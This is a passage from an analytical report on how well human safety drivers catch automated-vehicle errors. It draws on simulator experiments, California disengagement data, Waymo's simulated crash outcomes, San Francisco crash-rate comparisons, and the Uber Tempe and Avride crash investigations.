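Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a moving simulator, where each experienced six silent failures. These included a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a construction zone and a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle. One group had no special display. The other groups saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around the objects the software had detected, the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, or both. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran into the hazard, or both.

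Overall, drivers took over in 85.5% of the failures, and the displays made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.2). But with only 12 drivers per group, the experiment could have missed a useful benefit. Wang and colleagues calculated that they had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than the group without a display, on a scale that went up to 7, and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over. But the drivers gave these ratings after each event, so catching a failure may have made them feel more aware. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

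Displays of the planned path could make supervision worse. Showing the path alone raised drivers' trust by about 16 points, and showing it with boxes raised trust by about 21, while the average across all drivers was 46. Neither display significantly raised awareness in the direct comparison with the group that had no display. More trust without more awareness is worrying because drivers with high trust were more likely to crash on the Gothenburg track.

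The best display may depend on the type of error. Waymo's cars detected stopped school buses and deep water but then chose the wrong response. A display that drew a box around the bus might have reassured a supervisor, whereas one that showed the car's planned path past the bus would have revealed the mistake.

Road conditions affected takeovers much more than the displays did. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds earlier for hazards in plain view than for hazards that were hidden at first. In the statistical model, the odds of taking over were about 15 times lower at night and nine times higher for visible hazards. Drivers' measured awareness was slightly lower at night, although the paper's discussion suggests it was higher.

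The 85.5% success rate is probably higher than the share of crashes the drivers would have avoided. A takeover counted as successful if the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than 10% of the way before the collision. The simulator then skipped the rest of the event, so the experiment did not test whether the car would have stopped or steered clear. On average, drivers took control 1.1 seconds before impact. At 30 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² has to start braking about one second before impact to stop in time, so some of the takeovers counted as successful would probably have ended in collisions.

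The number of events is also uncertain. Forty-eight drivers with six failures each should produce 288 events, but the results table contains 218. The success rate could be anywhere from 65% to 89%, depending on how many of the other 70 failures the drivers caught.

*‘A false sense of security’*, from the University of Toronto, describes a test of another type of display, which shows how close the automation is to its limits and signals when the driver should take over. Such a display could prepare a driver for difficult conditions that the software can detect, such as heavy rain. Like a takeover request, though, it is unlikely to help with a silent failure.

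In shared steering, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel throughout, which keeps the driver physically involved. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared it with traded steering, in which the automation steers alone until the driver applies enough force to take over. The 24 participants, from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, wore virtual reality headsets and overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h on a two-lane road. In each of eight automated runs, lasting less than two minutes, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

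Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner with shared steering. Their shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist was 0.35 standard deviations longer (p = 0.03). These results suggest a greater safety margin, but they don't show how many crashes would be avoided, and George and colleagues did not design the experiment to evaluate collision avoidance.

The difference in reaction times may come partly from the measurement. With shared steering, the reaction time ended when the driver's force opposed the automation's, which could happen as soon as the wheel pulled against hands that were holding it steady. Time to collision does not have this problem, so it is better evidence of a benefit, though the effect is smaller.

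Drivers also tended to report more control in runs where they reacted later, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. How in control a supervisor feels may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly they will respond. Shared steering could suit driver assistance in private cars, but not tests of whether a robotaxi can drive alone.

### How well the results apply to real supervisors

In Wang and colleagues' simulator, a failure occurred roughly every five minutes, about 4,000 times as often as in the earlier example of a car that makes one dangerous error every 333 hours. Frequent failures probably make experimental catch rates too high, since Fu and colleagues found that the automation's misses keep drivers vigilant. Letting participants know what to expect has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues let drivers practise on a silent failure first, and George and colleagues warned drivers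 that the car might cause a collision.

Short sessions also tend to make supervisors look better than they would over a full shift. A 40-minute drive should capture much of the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during prolonged monitoring. Green cites research by Missy Cummings in which the average simulator driver on a dull four-lane road began to lose attention after 20 minutes, and some after only eight. But no single session can reproduce the complacency that may develop over months with a reliable car.

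Volunteers know that researchers are watching them. Green argues that this puts them on their best behaviour, which would again make experimental catch rates too high. The results probably overstate catch rates more for owners, who often drive alone, than for safety drivers whose employers film them.

The absence of physical danger probably has the opposite effect. Ebinger and colleagues found that people monitored the car more and took over more often when the simulation involved higher risk. If real danger makes people even more careful, simulator studies underestimate how often people catch failures. Even on the Gothenburg track, drivers may have assumed that the organisers would not let them have a serious crash.

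Pipkorn argues that simulators may exaggerate how much automation harms driving, because they reproduce motion and distance imperfectly and make it easy to stage extreme events. In Pipkorn's track and road experiments with takeover requests, drivers did not have the severe delays found in earlier simulator studies, but the automation also gave them more notice than in those studies.

Selection and training should make safety drivers better at the task than students, at least when they are new to the job, so experiments with volunteers probably underestimate professionals. However, classroom training did not prevent the Gothenburg crashes, and safety drivers could lose some of their advantage as they gain experience with a reliable car.

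Researchers also tend to choose sudden emergencies. Some real errors develop more slowly, as when the Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down for floodwater but kept going. Experiments with three-second emergencies probably underestimate how many slower errors a supervisor would catch.

These biases work in both directions and their sizes are unknown, so neither 72% nor 85.5% is a reliable catch rate for public roads. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable because both groups face the same artificial conditions. Measuring the catch rate directly on public roads would require about 25,000 hours of supervised driving to observe 76 errors, the number on the Gothenburg track, at a rate of one dangerous error every 333 hours. Only a company with a fleet of test cars is likely to have that much driving.

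## Fleet records: how often trained safety drivers prevent crashes

Some companies' records of supervised driving are public. California collected counts of takeovers for more than a decade. In 2020 Waymo published simulations of what its cars would have done if their safety drivers had not stepped in. These records contain the best evidence that professional supervision can work, but they were not designed to measure what share of failures safety drivers catch.

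### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies with testing permits to report each year how far their cars had driven in automated mode and how often that mode had disengaged. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take immediate control.

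Test cars drove more than nine million miles in the latest reporting year, December 2024 to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). About 4.2 million of those miles had no safety driver. The year before, only 0.55 million of 4.5 million miles had no safety driver, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The company counts below come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a summary of the state data by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

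| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Waymo does most of its California driving under a deployment permit, and the rule exempted those miles. Its count in the table therefore leaves out its best-established service and may come largely from newer routes or software, so the table doesn't show that Zoox's software is three times as good as Waymo's. The California DMV also warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

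Companies also counted disengagements differently. An early review on the robotics site Robohub found that Cruise listed mostly "planned" disengagements, although the reports were supposed to cover only unplanned ones, which it left out. Years later, the trade publication The Robot Report noted that each company still decided what to count. Companies usually tell safety drivers to disengage if they have any doubt, so a cautious driver raises the count even when the software is no worse.

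Even perfect counts would not reveal how well the drivers supervise. In the earlier notation for dangerous errors (*e*), the catch rate (*c*) and needless interventions (*m*), the number of takeovers started by the driver is:

driver takeovers per mile = ec + m

Suppose two companies each report one takeover every 20,000 miles. At the first, the car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver catches half of them. At the second, the car makes a dangerous error every 40,000 miles and the driver catches them all, but also takes over needlessly once every 40,000 miles. The first company has an uncaught error every 20,000 miles and the second has none, even though they report the same takeover rate. Similarly, a falling takeover rate can mean that the software has improved or that the driver is noticing fewer of its mistakes.

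California abolished the reports in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that they gave no meaningful safety insight and that the old rule had covered precautionary and routine interventions. That description is broader than the definition in the Assembly's paper, so the state's own documents disagree about what companies had to report.

### How quickly test drivers took over

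Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first round of reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove 424,331 of the 460,097 automated miles. Its cars disengaged about 1.1 times per 1,000 miles, compared with 980 for Mercedes-Benz.

Hardware and software failures were the most common cause, followed by takeovers the driver started. Companies also blamed faded lane markings, traffic lights the car did not detect properly, cyclists, pedestrians, emergency vehicles, reckless drivers, rain and sun glare. They cited construction zones too, more than a decade before California barred Waymo from its freeways.

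Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times. After a system failure, drivers took a mean of 0.83 seconds to react in Google's 165 cases and 0.84 seconds in Mercedes-Benz's 487. Dixit and colleagues found no significant difference in reaction times between city streets and highways or between causes, but some groups were very small, with only five cases involving construction zones.

These times are shorter than the 2.4 seconds that supervisors took in Merat and Jamson's simulator, but they measure an easier task. Under California's rule, the clock started when the car alerted the driver to a failure, whereas a driver would also need time to notice a silent failure. Mercedes-Benz's times had a standard deviation of 0.90 seconds, which was larger than their mean. Since a reaction time cannot be negative, a minority of the company's drivers must have taken far longer than the average.

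Reaction times rose as each company accumulated miles, with a correlation of 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz (p = 0.007) and 0.161 for Google (p = 0.029). Dixit and colleagues attribute this to growing trust, which fits the theory of complacency. But miles driven account for only 1.5% and 2.6% of the variation (the squared correlations). The miles were also each company's total, not each driver's, so new drivers or a change in the kinds of failure could have produced the same pattern.

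Dixit and colleagues also found that drivers took over more often on their own initiative in months with more automatic disengagements per mile (correlation 0.73). They think the failures reduced drivers' trust, but a poor software release could equally have increased both automatic disengagements and driver takeovers.

They expect owners to react more slowly than test drivers, partly because an older braking experiment found that people reacted about 0.27 seconds later in their own cars. The fleet records don't include owners and so provide no direct evidence on this.

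Google also used simulation to examine 69 takeovers that its drivers had made for safety reasons. Without the driver, 13 would have ended in a collision, or about one every 33,000 miles. Google's cars had nine crashes over the same total distance, and Dixit and colleagues' table lists none of them as the automated car's fault. Later, in February 2016, a driver did not prevent a crash in which a Google car, still in automated mode, hit a vehicle that it had wrongly predicted would give way.

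### Waymo's simulated outcomes

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to a much longer record. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in the Phoenix area in 2019, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. The paper also covers 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020.

For each takeover, the engineers loaded the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data into a simulator. They then let the same software version the car had been running drive on for a few seconds. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user, the car might have collided with them without the takeover.

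An overlap between the simulated car and another road user did not automatically count as a crash, because the other person might have behaved differently. For example, a Waymo car might slow for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the safety driver might take over and keep going, so the driver behind never needs to brake. Replaying that driver's recorded movement behind a slowing car would show a rear-end collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. In such cases, the engineers replaced the recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a crash.

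Schwall and colleagues report 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, where a contact can be as slight as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Two of the contacts they count as simulated also happened on the road. In both, the safety driver had already taken over, and the simulation gave a somewhat worse result without the takeover, so they counted the simulated version. The record therefore contains 20 real contacts and 27 takeovers where contact occurred only in simulation.

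| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Front to rear | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, with one vehicle crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching a stopped Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In supervised driving there were 19 real contacts, and the simulations imply that there would have been 46 without takeovers. Safety drivers therefore prevented 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%. Dividing 29 by 47 gives 62%, but the 47 include one actual contact in driverless operation, and the 29 include two real contacts that the safety driver did not prevent.

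This figure estimates how much supervision reduced contacts, whereas a catch rate measures how often safety drivers catch the software's dangerous errors. Other people's mistakes contributed to nearly all of the 47 contacts. In all 14 actual front-to-rear contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and in eight of them the Waymo car was stopped. A safety driver can seldom prevent that kind of contact. If front-to-rear contacts are left out, safety drivers prevented between 25 and 27 of the remaining 31, or 81% to 87%. The figure is a range because the paper does not identify the types of the two contacts that followed a takeover.

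The software most clearly contributed to six of the simulated contacts. In four, the Waymo car turned right across a vehicle that was trying to pass it on the right. In the other two, it moved sideways in front of a vehicle in the next lane, and one of those vehicles was going more than 30 mph over the speed limit. Safety drivers took over in all six cases, and neither kind occurred among the actual contacts. This is a good result, but the sample is so small that the 95% interval for the share of such errors that prompt a takeover runs from 54% to 100%.

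The true share could also be lower because the paper counts only errors that led to contact, real or simulated. If a car ran a red light at an empty intersection while the safety driver looked elsewhere, that error would not be among the 47.

The simulation adds uncertainty. In one case, a driver came the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed the other driver would never have reacted, because they thought the driver was badly impaired or tired. In other cases the model gave each road user a single fixed response, although real people's responses vary. The reduction would fall from 59% to 49% if 9 of the 27 simulated contacts would not have happened, and rise to 65% if the model missed 9 others.

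Waymo had a commercial interest in the result and used its own proprietary models of human behaviour. It also relied on such simulations to help judge whether its cars were ready. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company compares the estimated collision rates with human benchmarks. Waymo checks parts of the simulation on closed courses, for example whether the real car brakes as hard as the simulated one.

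The results for more serious contacts are more encouraging. Two supervised crashes deployed an airbag in one of the vehicles. In one crash, a car doing 57 mph in a 35 mph zone hit the back of the Waymo car, and in the other, a driver ran a red light. The simulations predict another five airbag crashes without the safety drivers, so takeovers cut the number from about seven to two, a 71% reduction. With only seven cases, the interval around that figure runs from 29% to 96%, before allowing for any error in the simulation.

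Safety drivers achieved this by taking over very often. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation, so there were at least 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles on average. In California in 2020, Waymo reported one disengagement every 29,945 miles, according to The Robot Report. Most of the difference probably arises because Schwall and colleagues counted every switch to manual driving, including routine ones.

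The conditions were also favourable. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, taught them about fatigue, restricted their phone use and monitored them continually for drowsiness. The cars stayed off the road in heavy rain and dust storms. The results show what a well-run programme could do with the software of 2019, and they may not apply to other companies or to software that errs less often. Waymo's 174 California disengagements are a much newer record of its supervised driving, but the count alone is not enough to tell how many of them prevented a crash.

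### Supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco

Another way to look for the safety driver's effect is to compare crash rates with and without one. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) makes this comparison for San Francisco's streets, excluding freeways, with Uber drivers as the human benchmark.

| Fleet | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
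|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Supervised automated cars, December 2019 to November 2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless, September 2022 to August 2023 | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides, March 2022 to August 2023 | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides, June 2022 to August 2023 | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

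The supervised cars, from Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox, crashed about as often as Uber drivers. This comparison probably understates how well the supervised cars did, because companies testing automated cars had to report even minor damage, while Uber drivers may not have told Uber about every scrape. Two research fleets of ride-hail cars, which Cruise used for its benchmark, had 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles. Chen and Shladover suspect that Cruise's benchmark is too high, partly because the researchers may have counted some crashes twice. Still, the true human rate could be well above 15.5 per million miles.

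This problem may affect injury crashes less. The supervised cars had 23 injury crashes, or 2.5 per million miles, compared with 3.7 per million miles for Uber ride-hail drivers. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and Chen and Shladover warn that companies' crash narratives sometimes mention only injuries inside the automated car. The figures suggest that unfinished software and a safety driver together were no more dangerous than a ride-hail driver, but they don't show how much the safety driver contributed.

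The crash reports show that in 26 of the 145 supervised crashes (18%), the car's automation had disengaged just before impact, so a person had control, but too late or to no effect. In half of the supervised crashes, the automated car was stopped, so the safety driver could do little to prevent the crash. Like the federal data, the reports leave out successful takeovers.

One way to try to get around that gap is to compare the supervised and driverless rows, but the results for Waymo and Cruise conflict. Waymo's driverless rate was slightly lower than its supervised rate, as if safety drivers made no difference. Cruise's combined driverless rate was 60.5, or 3.9 times its supervised rate. If everything else had been equal, safety drivers would have prevented about 74% of crashes.

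The supervised and driverless fleets were far from equal in other ways. A company removes the safety driver once it believes the software is good enough, so supervised fleets contain more unfinished software. If Waymo's driverless software made a tenth as many dangerous errors as the software in its supervised cars, equal crash rates would mean that safety drivers caught 90% of errors, but if the software was equally good in both, they would mean that safety drivers caught none. The crash data are consistent with either possibility. Waymo's driverless cars later had a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, but this doesn't show how many errors safety drivers catch.

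The supervised row also mixes four companies at different stages, and Chen and Shladover do not give separate supervised rates for Waymo and Cruise. The two companies' disengagement reports would not have predicted the later difference in their crash rates. In 2020 Cruise reported one disengagement every 28,520 miles, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Two years later Cruise's driverless cars were crashing about four times as often as Waymo's, though both companies' software had changed by then.

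The driverless cars also drove different routes and worked more at night, when there was less traffic. Waymo's 14 crashes are also too few to give a precise rate. The 95% interval runs from about 8 to 24 crashes per million miles, so removing the safety driver could have made crashes much more or much less common without this comparison showing it.

Chen and Shladover also used different data sources, taking supervised crashes from reports to the DMV and driverless ones from federal files and another state agency. Jang found that in the federal files, Waymo enters "None" as the driver type for driverless cars, while Cruise enters a remote operator. Selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Injury comparisons are also biased because a safety driver is one more person who can get hurt, and 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car,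 compared with 3% of supervised ones.

Waymo's Phoenix data come closer to a fair comparison, since supervised and driverless driving took place in the same area and nearly the same period. But the driverless cars had only one contact in 65,000 miles. At the supervised rate they would have had 0.2 on average, so the difference could easily be chance.

### The data that would yield a catch rate

Calculating a catch rate requires counting both the errors that safety drivers corrected and those they missed. Companies can estimate the number of corrected errors by simulating what would have happened without each takeover, as Waymo did, and counting only the cases in which the software was about to do something dangerous. The share of takeovers that prevented a collision depends heavily on which takeovers a researcher includes. It was under 0.1% of all disengagements in Waymo's paper, 19% of the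 safety-related takeovers that Google examined, and 68% in a study by Song and colleagues, cited by Chen and Shladover, of the events leading up to crashes.

Missed errors are harder to find. Some end in a crash, but others end in a near miss, or in nothing because the road was empty. To count them, analysts would have to search recordings of ordinary driving for times when the car passed close to another road user, ran a red light or forced someone to swerve, including times when the safety driver did nothing. They would also need to record how much warning the driver had, to distinguish a driver's lapse from an error that nobody could have corrected.

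The counts need to come with miles driven in each setting, such as intersections, construction zones, school pick-up areas, freeways and wet roads at night, because an overall average can be misleading. In Waymo's results, for example, safety drivers prevented nearly all the angled contacts but almost none of those from behind.

To measure a catch rate of about 90% to within three percentage points, a company would need to observe roughly 384 dangerous errors. At one error every 10,000 miles, that would take 3.8 million miles of driving, a little more than Waymo's test mileage in the latest California reports. Measuring the rate equally precisely in each of ten settings would take ten times as many miles. If the software made a dangerous error only once every 100,000 miles, measuring just the overall rate would take 38 million miles.

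California's new rules will supply some of this data. Companies must report their mileage under every type of permit and each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure. The rules define a system failure as a malfunction that stops the software from driving reliably, which may exclude silent failures. If a safety driver brakes because the car has misjudged a cyclist while its sensors and software are working normally, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

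Test fleets must also report hard braking in automated mode, but only where the speed limit is at least 35 mph, which excludes most streets in San Francisco, where the limit is 25 mph or lower. A company can qualify for driverless testing with 50,000 supervised miles and a written safety case, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). If its cars made one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, its safety drivers would have faced about five errors by then. Even if they caught all five, their true catch rate could be below 50%.

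## Crash investigations: safety drivers who did not prevent the collision

A safety driver may fail to prevent a crash because they were not paying attention or had too little time. Investigators can tell which if they know when the hazard came into view, how much room the car needed to stop and where the driver was looking. They had all this information for the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian. The public files on newer crashes of supervised Avride and Tesla cars contain much less.

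### What the Uber car detected

Just before 10 pm on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road with a 45 mph limit, away from any crosswalk. The Uber car, a modified Volvo SUV, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with one operator at the wheel. Its radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

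| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object standing still |
| 4.2 | It classifies her as a vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | It switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
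| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, finds it can no longer steer around her and suppresses braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

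The software predicted an object's path from its classification and previous positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions, so it never detected that Herzberg was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them.

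Uber had designed the software to hold back braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because false alarms could have made the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car did not alert the operator. If the software then calculated that its maximum braking could not prevent the crash, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

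The one-second delay may have mattered less than Uber's limit on how abruptly the car could brake. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. The Volvo's brakes were capable of about 9 m/s². Braking at full strength from the same moment would have been just enough to stop the car before the impact.

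Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own collision warning and emergency braking. Uber switched these off during automated driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming ideal sensors and no response from the driver. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing centre, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

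Volvo's warning alone might have been enough to prevent the collision. Google's test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to react to an alert. If the Uber operator had braked fully that soon after the warning, the car would have stopped about 30 feet short of Herzberg. Someone looking at a phone could take longer to react, though.

### What an attentive operator could have done

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked up too late to stop the car. It was then about 60 feet from Herzberg and would have needed about 66 feet to stop even if Vasquez had braked immediately. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

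An attentive operator would have had more time to react. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was about 243 feet away and Herzberg was entering the next lane. NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time. Because the driver might have seen Herzberg earlier, NTSB put the available time at two to four seconds.

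The 1.9-second figure seems cautious. The investigators appear to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car takes to stop from the time left before impact, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover in that time without braking. The car needed about 73 of the 243 feet to stop, which left the driver about 2.6 seconds to start braking.

The difference matters because supervisors react slowly. In Merat and Jamson's simulator, they took about 2.4 seconds to respond to a vehicle emerging from the side. An operator in Tempe who took that long would have stopped just in time according to the distance calculation, but would have been half a second too late according to the NTSB's. Late braking would probably still have helped, since in Volvo's simulations Herzberg usually got out of the car's path when it began braking only 1.4 seconds before the impact.

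Green, a human-factors consultant, disagrees, arguing that many ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg in the poor light and that supervisors perform worse than ordinary drivers. The evidence on visibility is mixed. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same SUV at the site could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The car's forward video first shows Herzberg about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited at the same hour could see considerably better than the video suggests.

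Green accepts that Vasquez would have been more likely to avoid the crash if she had been looking at the road. Given the time available, an attentive operator would have had a good chance of stopping the car or at least slowing it substantially, but it is less certain that they would have avoided hitting Herzberg.

### How Uber supervised its operators

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. A supervisor who looked away 34% of the time would miss about a third of the errors that needed an immediate response.

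Uber had given the safety driver three weeks of training, which included avoiding moving pedestrian dummies on a closed course. She had completed the same test route 73 times in automated mode, had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance award in late 2017. Investigators ruled out fatigue. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attributed her phone use to automation complacency after many successful trips.

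Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after a report that someone had broken a rule. Uber caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. With so few checks, the actual number was probably higher. The investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed any video of Vasquez before the crash.

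Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried a second employee, who sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a simpler tablet for this task and removed the second person so it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise used two people per car at the time. The second employee was often busy with the laptop and would have missed some hazards, but Vasquez would have found it much harder to watch a show with a colleague beside her.

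After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also required a break after two hours at the wheel instead of 4.5, but most of the decline in vigilance occurs within the first half hour.

Other changes made the car less dependent on the operator. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped its own software from suppressing braking and made the software keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber also limited testing to 25 mph. At that speed, a car can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph.

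The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as factors.

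### The prosecution and the moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a prison sentence of at least a year, according to KTNV. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). The plea agreement allowed the conviction to become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, and she also had to pay restitution. Uber faced no criminal charges. Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023) quotes the county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, as saying that safety must always be a driver's first priority, whatever technology is available.

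The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's comparison the operator absorbs the blame to protect the technology and the company behind it.

Much of the Tempe case fits this description. Uber chose to switch off Volvo's emergency braking, suppress its own system's braking and remove the second employee, and its software failed to recognise a pedestrian for more than five seconds. But prosecutors charged only the operator. Green adds that the police judged Vasquez by the standards of people driving ordinary cars, although passive monitoring predictably makes people slower to react and less attentive. He says that assigning blame should take into account that nobody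 intends to become complacent.

Vasquez had a clear view, a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, so the crash can also be blamed on her failure to do her job. Complacency may explain why an operator's mind wanders after 73 trips, but she began streaming the show before the car reached a public road and kept it on for the whole drive, although Uber had told her not to use a phone. She also told investigators that she had been using the work tablet just before the crash, but according to its records she had not touched it.

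Vasquez's choice does not excuse Uber. The 18 other phone users suggest a general problem, which Uber could have found by watching its own video. The idea of a moral crumple zone is therefore more persuasive as a criticism of charging only Vasquez than as a defence of what she did. It would apply more fully to an attentive supervisor whose car swerved too suddenly to correct.

### Avride's crashes in Dallas and Austin

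On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of Avride cars. In every crash, the automated system was driving and an operator was in the driver's seat. Most happened after Avride began carrying Uber passengers in part of Dallas in December 2025, and others were in Austin. The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

NHTSA investigators watched video of every crash and sorted the cars' mistakes into the types below in *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026). They did not count how many crashes involved each type. The examples come from Jones's *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* and The Next Web's *Uber’s robotaxi partner crashed 16 times in four months*.

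| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Changing lanes into another vehicle or its path | A taxi merged into a van while avoiding a truck |
| Not slowing or stopping for a slow or stopped vehicle ahead | None described |
| Not slowing for or avoiding a vehicle entering the lane | Probably some of the crashes in which other drivers turned into the taxi |
| Hitting a stationary object that partly blocked the lane | One car hit a dumpster, and another hit the open door of a parked pickup, causing the injury |

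Operators have more time to respond to some of these mistakes than others. A dumpster or stopped vehicle is often visible for several seconds, so an attentive operator has a reasonable chance of braking. But the operator may expect the car to steer around the obstacle at the last moment, and by the time it's clear that the car won't, there may be little room left to stop.

A bad lane change can lead to a collision much faster. Two cars 1.9 metres wide, side by side in the middle of 3.5-metre lanes, are about 1.6 metres apart. If one moves sideways at one metre per second, they touch after 1.6 seconds, or after 0.8 seconds at two metres per second. At first, the operator may be unable to tell a dangerous lane change from a safe one, and may have to check a mirror before correcting it. Steering back takes less time than stopping, so an operator might prevent the slower collision but would have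 almost no chance of preventing the faster one.

Jones found only one crash in which the report noted that the operator tried to intervene. The Next Web goes further, saying an operator tried to intervene in only one of the 16 crashes. This may be true, but a company's narrative can leave out what the operator did. For example, Platform Aeronaut reproduces a report of another Avride crash, in which a pickup ran a red light and hit the car. The narrative describes the traffic light, the point of contact and the airbags but does not mention the operator.

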